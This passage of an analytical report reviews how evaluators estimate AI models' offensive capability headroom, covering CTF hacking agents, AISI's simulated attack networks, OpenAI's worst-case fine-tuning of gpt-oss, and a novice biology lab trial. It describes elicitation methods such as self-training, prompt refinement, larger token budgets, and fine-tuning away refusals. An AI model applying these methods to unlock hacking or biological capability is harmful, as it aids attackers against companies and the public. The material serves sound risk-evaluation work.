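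Some of the 52-point rise on InterCode may come from a newer model instead of the five weeks of work. Petrov and Volkov attribute both scores to GPT-4o, but the paper they cite for the 40% dates from 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the lower score probably belongs to an older model. Separating the two effects would require running GPT-4o with the original agent, or the older model with Palisade's agent.

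The size of the headroom depends on how much of the rise came from elicitation. If all of it did, the benchmark's creators missed more than half of what their model could do. They missed less if the model caused part of the rise, but their result then went out of date sooner.

### Two competitions for AI agents

Petrov and Volkov proposed paying outsiders to find what a single team misses. In March 2025, they worked with the security training company Hack The Box to open two competitions to AI agents, with prizes totaling $7,500.

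| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Teams registered | 403 | 8,129 |
| Teams that solved at least one challenge | 158 | 3,994 |
| Challenges | 20 | 62 |
| AI agents entered | 7 | 4 |
| Palisade's own agents among them | 2 | 3 |
| Best outside agent | 19 solved, rank 20 | 20 solved, rank 859 |
| Palisade's best agent | 19 solved, rank 21 | 5 solved, rank 2,496 |

In the first competition, the outsiders hardly changed the estimate. Palisade's better agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding program, with a prompt for CTF challenges. It solved as many challenges as the best outside agent, CAI, but ranked one place lower because ties went to the faster team. Palisade's other agent used the design from its InterCode work and solved only 14. The organisers had tried that design on older challenges and set the difficulty so that it would solve about half. If they had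 relied on it alone, they would have missed five challenges that Claude Code could solve.

In the second competition, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. Petrov and Volkov say this was because about two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with another machine, which they had not designed their agent to do. The first competition contained only challenges that an agent could complete locally, so a score of 19 out of 20 there was no evidence of how an agent would do on challenges involving another machine. In the terms of the reactor case, challenges of that kind were a class of demand with no tests in it. The agent's weakness was easy to see once another team did better on the same tasks.

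The ranks depend on who counts as a competitor. In the first event, CAI came in the top 5% of registered teams, but the top 13% of those that solved anything. In Cyber Apocalypse, it came in the top 10.6% of registered teams, which Petrov and Volkov round down to 10%, and about the top 21% of those that solved anything. According to Hack The Box's own account, given in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the 20 challenges in the first event were easy, and people did far better than AI teams on the final multi-step ones.

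The crowd was also small. Palisade invited nine start-ups, three research groups and two AI developers. None of the start-ups accepted, but another, which had not been invited, asked to join and entered CAI. Including a few individuals, five outside teams took part in the first competition, and only CAI's team returned for the second. Petrov and Volkov suspect that the start-ups had no need to prove themselves in public. If so, some of the people best at eliciting hacking ability did not take part.

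The prize money also doesn't measure what the effort cost. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent, so the entire prize pool would have paid them $15 an hour. They were building a general tool and would probably have done most of that work anyway. Another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing programs and also solved 19 of the 20 challenges. On easy tasks, the extra 483 hours only made CAI faster. Nobody entered an agent built in 17 hours in the harder competition, so it is unclear how much the extra time helped there.

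### What one tinkerer could do for $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied an attacker with an open-weight model and a small budget. They used Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, which is now old. The attacker could not bring in a stronger model or outside knowledge, so the model had to improve using only its own successes and failures. They considered five changes the attacker could make.

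| Change | What it involves | When the attacker pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Starting the task again from scratch | During the attack |
| More rounds | Letting each attempt run for longer | During the attack |
| Prompt refinement | Having the model revise its instructions after a failure | During the attack |
| Self-training | Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks | Beforehand |
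| Workflow refinement | Having the model redesign the steps that the agent follows | Beforehand |

Wei and colleagues kept 36 InterCode tasks out of the practice set, and on these the unmodified agent succeeded 58% of the time on a single attempt. With eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, an attacker could raise this by more than 40% in relative terms, to about 81%, or eight more tasks. They put the cost at under $36. This is a cleaner comparison than the rise from 40% to 92% because the model stayed the same, so the whole gain comes from elicitation.

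Part of the gain comes from trying again, since the 58% is for one attempt and the improved figure allows several. The comparison is fair if the attacker can return to the starting point, as when searching for a flaw in a copy of a program, but not if the target is a login page that locks after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues call the second kind of target stateful, because earlier attempts change how it responds. Against such targets, the attacker has to prepare beforehand on similar practice tasks, and this preparation used more compute for less gain.

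All the benchmarks in the study allow starting over, so the 40% figure applies more to attackers who work on a stolen file or a downloaded program than to those who are already inside a company's network and might be noticed.

### Why trying again understates the threat

Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They estimate it from a larger number of attempts n, of which c succeeded:

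pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 3 of 12 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 75%. The formula treats the attempts as interchangeable, which is true of repeated sampling because the agent's memory is wiped before each attempt, so it can't learn from earlier failures.

Real attackers remember what went wrong in earlier attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Ten independent attempts will then succeed at least once 65% of the time. If the attacker instead learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by two percentage points, that figure rises to 88%. Littlewood and colleagues thought such a rising hazard rate was possible for human attackers.

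Wei and colleagues found that prompt refinement, which needed just one more call to the model after each failure, solved more tasks than repeated sampling did in the same number of attempts. It was the most effective of the five changes within their budget.

Wei and colleagues tried self-training, fine-tuning the model on only 33 of its own successful attempts. After five passes through them, it did better than the original on new tasks, whether it had one attempt or several. After ten passes, it did better still on single attempts at the practice tasks, but its answers became more alike, so further attempts helped less. An evaluator who measured only single attempts would therefore choose the ten-pass version, even though the five-pass version would be more useful to an attacker with time for many attempts.

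Wei and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier evaluations, including the safety reports for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several tried repeated sampling, with 3 to 30 attempts, and two varied the number of rounds. None tried prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

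That would be an improvement, but it shows a plateau only for those two techniques. An evaluator who runs a thousand fresh attempts with one fixed prompt could be falsely reassured, like the team in the earlier example that never tried technique B. Wei and colleagues also didn't try several things a real tinkerer might, such as reading through the failures or letting the agent search the web. Their 40% is one demonstrated gain, and other people with the same model could find a larger one.

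### A 32-step attack at different budgets

CTF challenges test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can combine skills, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine. A complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

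The table gives results from AISI's paper on the range and from its later tests.

| Model | Tokens per run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 runs complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | 6 of 10 runs complete |
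| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 3 of 10 runs complete |

These tests show the effects of model and token budget separately. At 10 million tokens, replacing GPT-4o with Opus 4.6, which came out 18 months later, raised the average by about eight steps. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens added another six. Switching to Mythos Preview at the larger budget added six more, about the same gain as from the tenfold increase in tokens.

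Mythos Preview's ten runs were uneven. If three completed all 32 steps and the average across all ten was 22, the other seven averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6.

The later version was a new checkpoint, a more recently trained copy of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed six of ten runs, up from three of ten. With so few runs, the difference could be chance. But the new checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A test result may therefore be out of date even if the model's name has not changed.

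### Had the curve flattened?

AISI found no plateau up to 100 million tokens. The number of steps rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, a curve that has no ceiling, like the Musa–Okumoto growth curve. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, so each further step took more tokens than the last. Opus 4.6 needed 10 million tokens for its first 9.8 steps and another 90 million for the next six.

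The absence of a ceiling matters most for an attacker with money. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If each tenfold increase in tokens kept adding six steps, completing the remaining 16 would take about 460 times as many tokens and cost about $39,000. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far, and the later steps may be harder. Most hobbyists could not afford that amount, but an intelligence service easily could. AISI notes that buying more tokens requires no particular technical skill, so of the differences between an evaluator and a rich attacker, this is the easiest for the attacker to exploit.

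As on AISI's shorter tasks, older models gained less from extra tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that GPT-4o's performance levelled off early as the token budget grew. Evaluators therefore can't measure how much a larger budget helps one model and add that amount to the next model's score as a fixed safety margin.

A fixed cap is still a sound way to measure a trend, provided that nobody reads the capped score as an estimate of what an attacker could achieve. For its separate set of shorter tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the tasks no longer distinguish them. AISI states that the cap and its simple agent understate what the models can do.

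Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on larger budgets, suggested a different guide, the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI explains that this should be high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, fall as the budget grows, and rise again once most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. In a made-up example, 2% of attempts succeed at $5 each, 20% at $20 and 24% at $60, so the cost per success is $250, then $100, then $250 again.

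An evaluator who wants to avoid waste would set the limit at $20, and so would a criminal who attacks hundreds of companies and doesn't care which attacks succeed. But a group that wants one particular company would pay $60 for the extra four percentage points, and would probably pay far more. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit only for attackers who also want to minimize that cost.

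### Open-weight models that stall

In July 2026, AISI tested two open-weight models on the same 32-step attack, again with up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Overall it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, but cost $1.19 per run, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2.

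GLM-5.2's plateau may not be a limit on what the model can do, because AISI did no elicitation specifically for the open models. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The estimate of headroom depends on which it was. If the agent loses track of the plan, a better workflow might get it past step 11, and Wei and colleagues' attacker could improve workflows cheaply. If it lacks the skill, it might need fine-tuning. AISI tested GLM-5.2 with a standard agent, but people who download the model can use a different one.

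### A harder network, solved at the first attempt

By the summer of 2026, The Last Ones was becoming too easy. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger defences and no planted route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

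In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By the same reasoning as in the reactor case, 12 successes in 12 runs mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this setting is at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

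The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. Engadget reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price per token, $50 would buy about 22 million tokens, so evaluators who capped runs at 10 million would probably have recorded no successes and seen no difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

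A misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI had intended. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge, which a real attacker would have had to do. The models still had no login details. AISI plans to test them separately with and without this access. Until it does, the results show what the models can do once inside this network, but not how often they could have got in.

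### What the simulations leave out

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about elicitation, because a better agent, a larger budget or a human guide could only have improved the best result on the same network. But the models might do worse against a real company, where the task would be different.

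The most important difference is that nobody was defending the network. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because the feature did not work well in the simulation. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were disabled too.

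Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that defenders would make a difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% in evading detection, up from 51%. A simulation in which nobody responds to alarms would not reveal how little evasion improved. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This finding and the Zero Energy result can both be correct because the targets were different.

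A larger budget could also become less useful when defenders are present. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of being caught in each hour. A run of 5.3 hours would go unnoticed 76% of the time, a run of 15.4 hours 45%, and a run of 42.6 hours only 11%. An attacker might lower this risk by doing much of the thinking away from the network. But in an undefended simulation a slow success counts as much as a fast one, so a curve of steps against tokens may climb further there than it would in a company that monitors its network.

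Other omissions make the simulated network harder to attack than it would be in real life. Zero Energy had no staff to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the design, thinks the network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that the centre thinks the newest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks on their own. The centre does not regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

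AISI could also reset its network after each run. An attacker cannot reset a company's network, but one who fails at one company can try another. The first Mythos Preview version completed three runs in ten. At that rate, an attacker who tried once on each of ten equally weak and undefended networks would have a 97% chance of taking over at least one.

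## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of its open-weight models

Most of the models in the hacking tests run only on their developers' computers. If somebody finds a new way to misuse one, the developer can block the method, close the account or withdraw the model. A developer that has released a model's weights can do none of these things. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that people who download the weights can copy, modify and share them out of the developer's sight, and that nobody can recall the copies.

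An estimate of remaining headroom therefore has to hold for much longer. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have a 10% chance each year of discovering a technique that unlocks a dangerous skill. The risk is then 10% for a closed model withdrawn after one year and 41% for an open-weight model over five years. Progress also accumulates, because when someone posts an improved version, others can build on it.

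Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and by 2025 people had published "uncensored" versions of several open models. Developers nevertheless tended to estimate the harm from an open release by how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version. OpenAI, where they worked, was preparing to release two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and they wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make the stronger one.

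### The attacker OpenAI assumed

In malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI's researchers played the attacker and trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The table gives the effort profile of the attacker they had in mind.

| Part of the profile | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Skill | Strong in machine learning, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch |
| Infrastructure | A good system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success |
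| Data | Able to collect expert material in the chosen field |
| Compute | A large budget, such as a seven-figure dollar sum of chip time |
| Time | Not stated |
| Number of people | Not stated |

For the training itself, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few attackers could match.

Zhang proposes that developers describe their attackers using six attributes before testing. Two of these, time horizon and organisational capacity, correspond to the last two rows of the table. The missing time horizon matters most here, since attackers can work on a released open-weight model for as long as they like.

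The compute assumption is generous, perhaps more than it first appears. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours. Wei and colleagues' attacker in the previous section paid at most $4.50 per H100-hour. At that price, the whole training run would cost about $9.5 million, also a seven-figure sum. That estimate leaves out failed experiments, data and salaries, but it suggests that people who can build such a model differ from those who can modify one more in expertise than in money.

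### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to answer expert questions using a web browser and to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. All four models are now old. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

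| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below o3, about level with the three open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that people usually pick up in the field | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
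| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below o3, above the open models |

In the first row, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts, so a test of the released version can miss much of what the model can do. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with fewer resources could probably have obtained a good part of it.

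The one-point lead over o3 in the second row means little, because o3 scores higher on the same test in OpenAI's model card. The model card's results are for the final version of gpt-oss, while the paper's are for a slightly earlier one.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

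The researchers also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini to see how much the training data mattered. OpenAI had removed hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological text. It had not made the same reduction for o4-mini, which had similar general abilities, yet o4-mini did no better on the biology tests once the researchers had removed its refusals too. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biological text. But halving the amount of one kind of text is different from removing particular documents, and the same paper lists restoring the removed documents as a possible source of further gains.

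### Results in hacking

Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking much less. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, gave it a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions. On professional-level challenges, its score rose by less than the margin of error and remained three points below o3's. They also tested models on five simulated networks, four of them easy, and no model completed any of them without hints.

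Removing refusals and giving the model a web browser had helped in biology but were of little use in hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks. It didn't try the browser in 74% of runs, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The team also tried imitating successful runs by a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points.

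To estimate what persistence could achieve, they fitted a curve to the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate on one attempt, and α is 1 if attempts are independent and smaller if a model that has failed a challenge once is likely to fail it again. With a hypothetical p of 20%, seven independent attempts would be enough for a 75% pass rate. According to the curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts, which would imply an α of only about 0.31 for the same p.

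Wallace and colleagues thought that 367 attempts might be practical for a well-resourced group searching open-source code, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The figure is uncertain. The model card describes 16 runs per challenge, and if the curve was fitted to those, 367 is more than twenty times the number of runs observed. The formula also implies that the model would eventually solve every challenge, so 367 is too low if it can never solve some of them. It is too high for attackers who learn from each failure, as those in Wei and colleagues' study did.

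### The reviewers and the release

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review the method. OpenAI says it preferred a review to having outsiders repeat the fine-tuning because the work took so many resources. The reviewers saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from a trial of the method on o4-mini. They also spent an hour questioning OpenAI's researchers.

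External experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the experts had marked as urgent. As a result, OpenAI added training on protocol errors and a test that used unpublished protocols, and described the assumed attacker more clearly.

OpenAI also explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
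| Let the model make several attempts and keep the best, in all the tests | It had tried similar methods in some tests and expected little further gain |
| Drop the published-protocol test from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | The test gave a signal that no other test provided |
| Measure how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse | Closed models seldom refused the mostly harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little |

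The third reply is fair for these tests, but it also shows a weakness in them. An open model appeals to attackers partly because it will do what a closed one refuses to do, and harmless questions that every model answers cannot measure this advantage.

METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations. The sixth was to provide clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that the decision was holistic, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft, and it says its conclusions did not change.

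OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after the fine-tuning, and the company released both models on 5 August 2025. The first version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states that the results contributed to the decision to release them. The abstract of the later conference version instead states that the results led the researchers to believe that the release would do limited net new harm.

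### How strong the bound is

OpenAI put much of its effort into fine-tuning, which evaluators don't test when they only prompt a model, and it had better equipment than most attackers. A small criminal group or a lone hobbyist in 2025 therefore probably couldn't have elicited more capability than OpenAI estimated, at least for the skills that OpenAI tested.

That conclusion is harder to justify when applied to everyone who will ever have the weights. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data were fairly small and had gaps, such as the absence of real zero-day flaws. They used simple agents, although other researchers had done better with agents that divide work among several copies of a model. Their paper's title refers to the worst case, but the model card describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds. Both descriptions make sense if "worst case" means the worst this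 team could produce with the tools of mid-2025.

The hacking result may understate what gpt-oss can do, because a model that stops too early or mismanages its time might do better in a well-designed agent. But several methods did little to help, so its best possible performance may not have been far above what OpenAI measured. The same effort might fall much further short with a 2026 model that makes good use of long runs.

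METR raises a case that the assumed budget excludes. A biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the new weights. An attacker who downloaded them would benefit from that work without needing the money or skill to do it. OpenAI treated this as outside its threat model and did not ask METR to assess it. Yet after an open-weight release, attackers can build on everything that honest users publish, so one attacker's budget is a poor limit on the total effort.

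An independent group could test the bound by trying to exceed it. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions private, with good reason, so the group would have to repeat the training at its own expense. SecureBio tested a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned. That test checked how OpenAI scored the model, but not whether someone else could have trained it better.

### Marginal and absolute capability

OpenAI asked whether the fine-tuned model reached High capability and, separately, how much it added to what attackers could already get from other open models.

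A model's marginal risk can change when other models are released. When SecureBio began its assessment, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model available for comparison, and fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An attacker would have found gpt-oss just as useful as before, but would have had more alternatives.

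Wallace and colleagues also compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with open models they had not fine-tuned, and they acknowledge that this underestimated the other models' worst cases. It makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which is a cautious error when judging how much risk its release adds. But it leaves a large gap in the evidence on the absolute danger from open models. Kimi K2 roughly matched fine-tuned gpt-oss on one biology test without any fine-tuning or browser. An attacker would choose whichever model was most capable after modification, and the study can't show which model that is because it modified only gpt-oss.

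Developers can also use marginal comparisons to justify a long series of releases that together make a large difference. Suppose the danger threshold is 100 points and the best open model scores 80. If each release scores four points higher than the last, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet the fifth release reaches the threshold. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

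OpenAI's case on absolute risk depends heavily on o3. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most tests, and OpenAI had placed o3 below the High threshold. But METR describes o3 as close to that threshold and notes that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was the published-protocol test, which one reviewer wanted to drop. The new test with unpublished protocols gives some support for placing o3 below High, because o3 also scored lower than the experts on it. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss generally ranked below o3, but they can't tell how far either model was from High.

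The marginal comparison is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because withholding it adds little safety if equally capable models are already available. It is much less useful to a government deciding how to prepare for biological attacks, which needs to know what the best open model can do after modification.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Some later reports go beyond refusal tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney et al., 2026) covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for a Meta model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes tests in the same fields and work by outside testers such as Irregular and Gray Swan.

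However, the safety result in Reflection AI's abstract is that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests. This figure is useful for predicting how the model will respond to people who use it as released, but of little use for predicting what an attacker could get from it by fine-tuning, since similar training reduced gpt-oss's refusals to almost nothing.

A developer of this size could afford the kind of test OpenAI ran. Beam's final stage of reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips over four weeks, or roughly seven million chip-hours. At $4.50 an hour, a million dollars would buy about 3% of those chip-hours, and Beam's newer chips probably cost more to rent than an H100.

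Worst-case fine-tuning might also add more to Beam's capabilities than it did to those of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected only modest gains from more training because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively. Reflection AI reports that Beam was still improving as it added more reinforcement learning, "with no sign of a plateau". Those measurements come from its general evaluation suite, and continuing at the same scale would cost an attacker millions of dollars, but they give a tester less reason to expect that further training will add little.

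## A laboratory trial with novices

OpenAI's fine-tuning tests measured what a skilled and well-funded team could get out of a model. Beginners with the same model will usually get less. They may ask a vague question, fail to notice a wrong answer, or get the right answer and then spoil the experiment. Expert evaluators can therefore overstate how much a model would help someone with little skill.

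In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of how much language models help beginners in a real laboratory. They call it the largest and longest of its kind.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

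Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up with pipettes and measuring RNA. Participants had a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

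The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The rates for separate tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

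| Task | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The difference in cell culture came closest to statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. The language-model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on each step except the last one in cloning.

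Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They did this after seeing the data, so the result is weaker evidence than the primary endpoint. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1.

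The same statistical model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas an effect of 1.42 multiplied across three tasks would give 2.9. One likely reason is that the same people tended to succeed at everything. In the internet group, about nine people produced the virus and about 14 completed the cloning. If the two had been unrelated, one or two people would have done both, but five did. A potential attacker who resembles those five is much more capable than the average beginner, even without an AI model.

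### What so few completions can rule out

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models. In a companion study, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Four of the 77 participants in the language-model group succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.0% to 12.6%. The trial therefore rules out the predicted 27% for similar novices under the same conditions.

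The trial provides much weaker evidence about smaller effects. For the primary endpoint, the ratio of the completion rate with the models to the rate with only the internet was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as for the per-task estimate by coincidence.) The models could therefore have cut the chance of finishing by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If beginners with only the internet finish 6.6% of the time, the upper limit implies that about 17% would finish with the models.

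Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a 90% chance of detecting that effect would require about 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as took part.

The lack of a significant difference is therefore compatible with an increase that would matter if many people tried. Out of 1,000 beginners, about 120 could finish the tasks instead of 66. But finishing the tasks would not enable them to build a dangerous virus. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project.

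### The same generation of models on paper

Tests without a laboratory gave very different results. According to a METR (2026) article by one of the trial's co-authors, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial's participants could use o3 from the first day.

Some of the difference comes from the user. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22% and novices with language models 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. If the novices used older models, that would explain part of the gap between their scores and the models' own, but they may also have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers.

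Even so, models help novices a lot on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy across several benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The ratio of those success rates is about 3.4, which is a fairer comparison with the laboratory's 1.42 than the paper's 4.16-fold improvement, which is a ratio of odds. The benefit varied by test. On a long-answer virology test, novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, which the paper treats as about equal.

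A model can answer a written question correctly without helping anyone notice that their cells look unhealthy. Newer benchmarks are closer to laboratory work but still don't test beginners. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether a model can plan molecular cloning, but says it does not measure whether models improve results at the bench. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because figures selected for papers may not show the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. These tasks test how well an agent interprets data, but a beginner must first produce the data and know what to show the agent.

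### How the participants used the models

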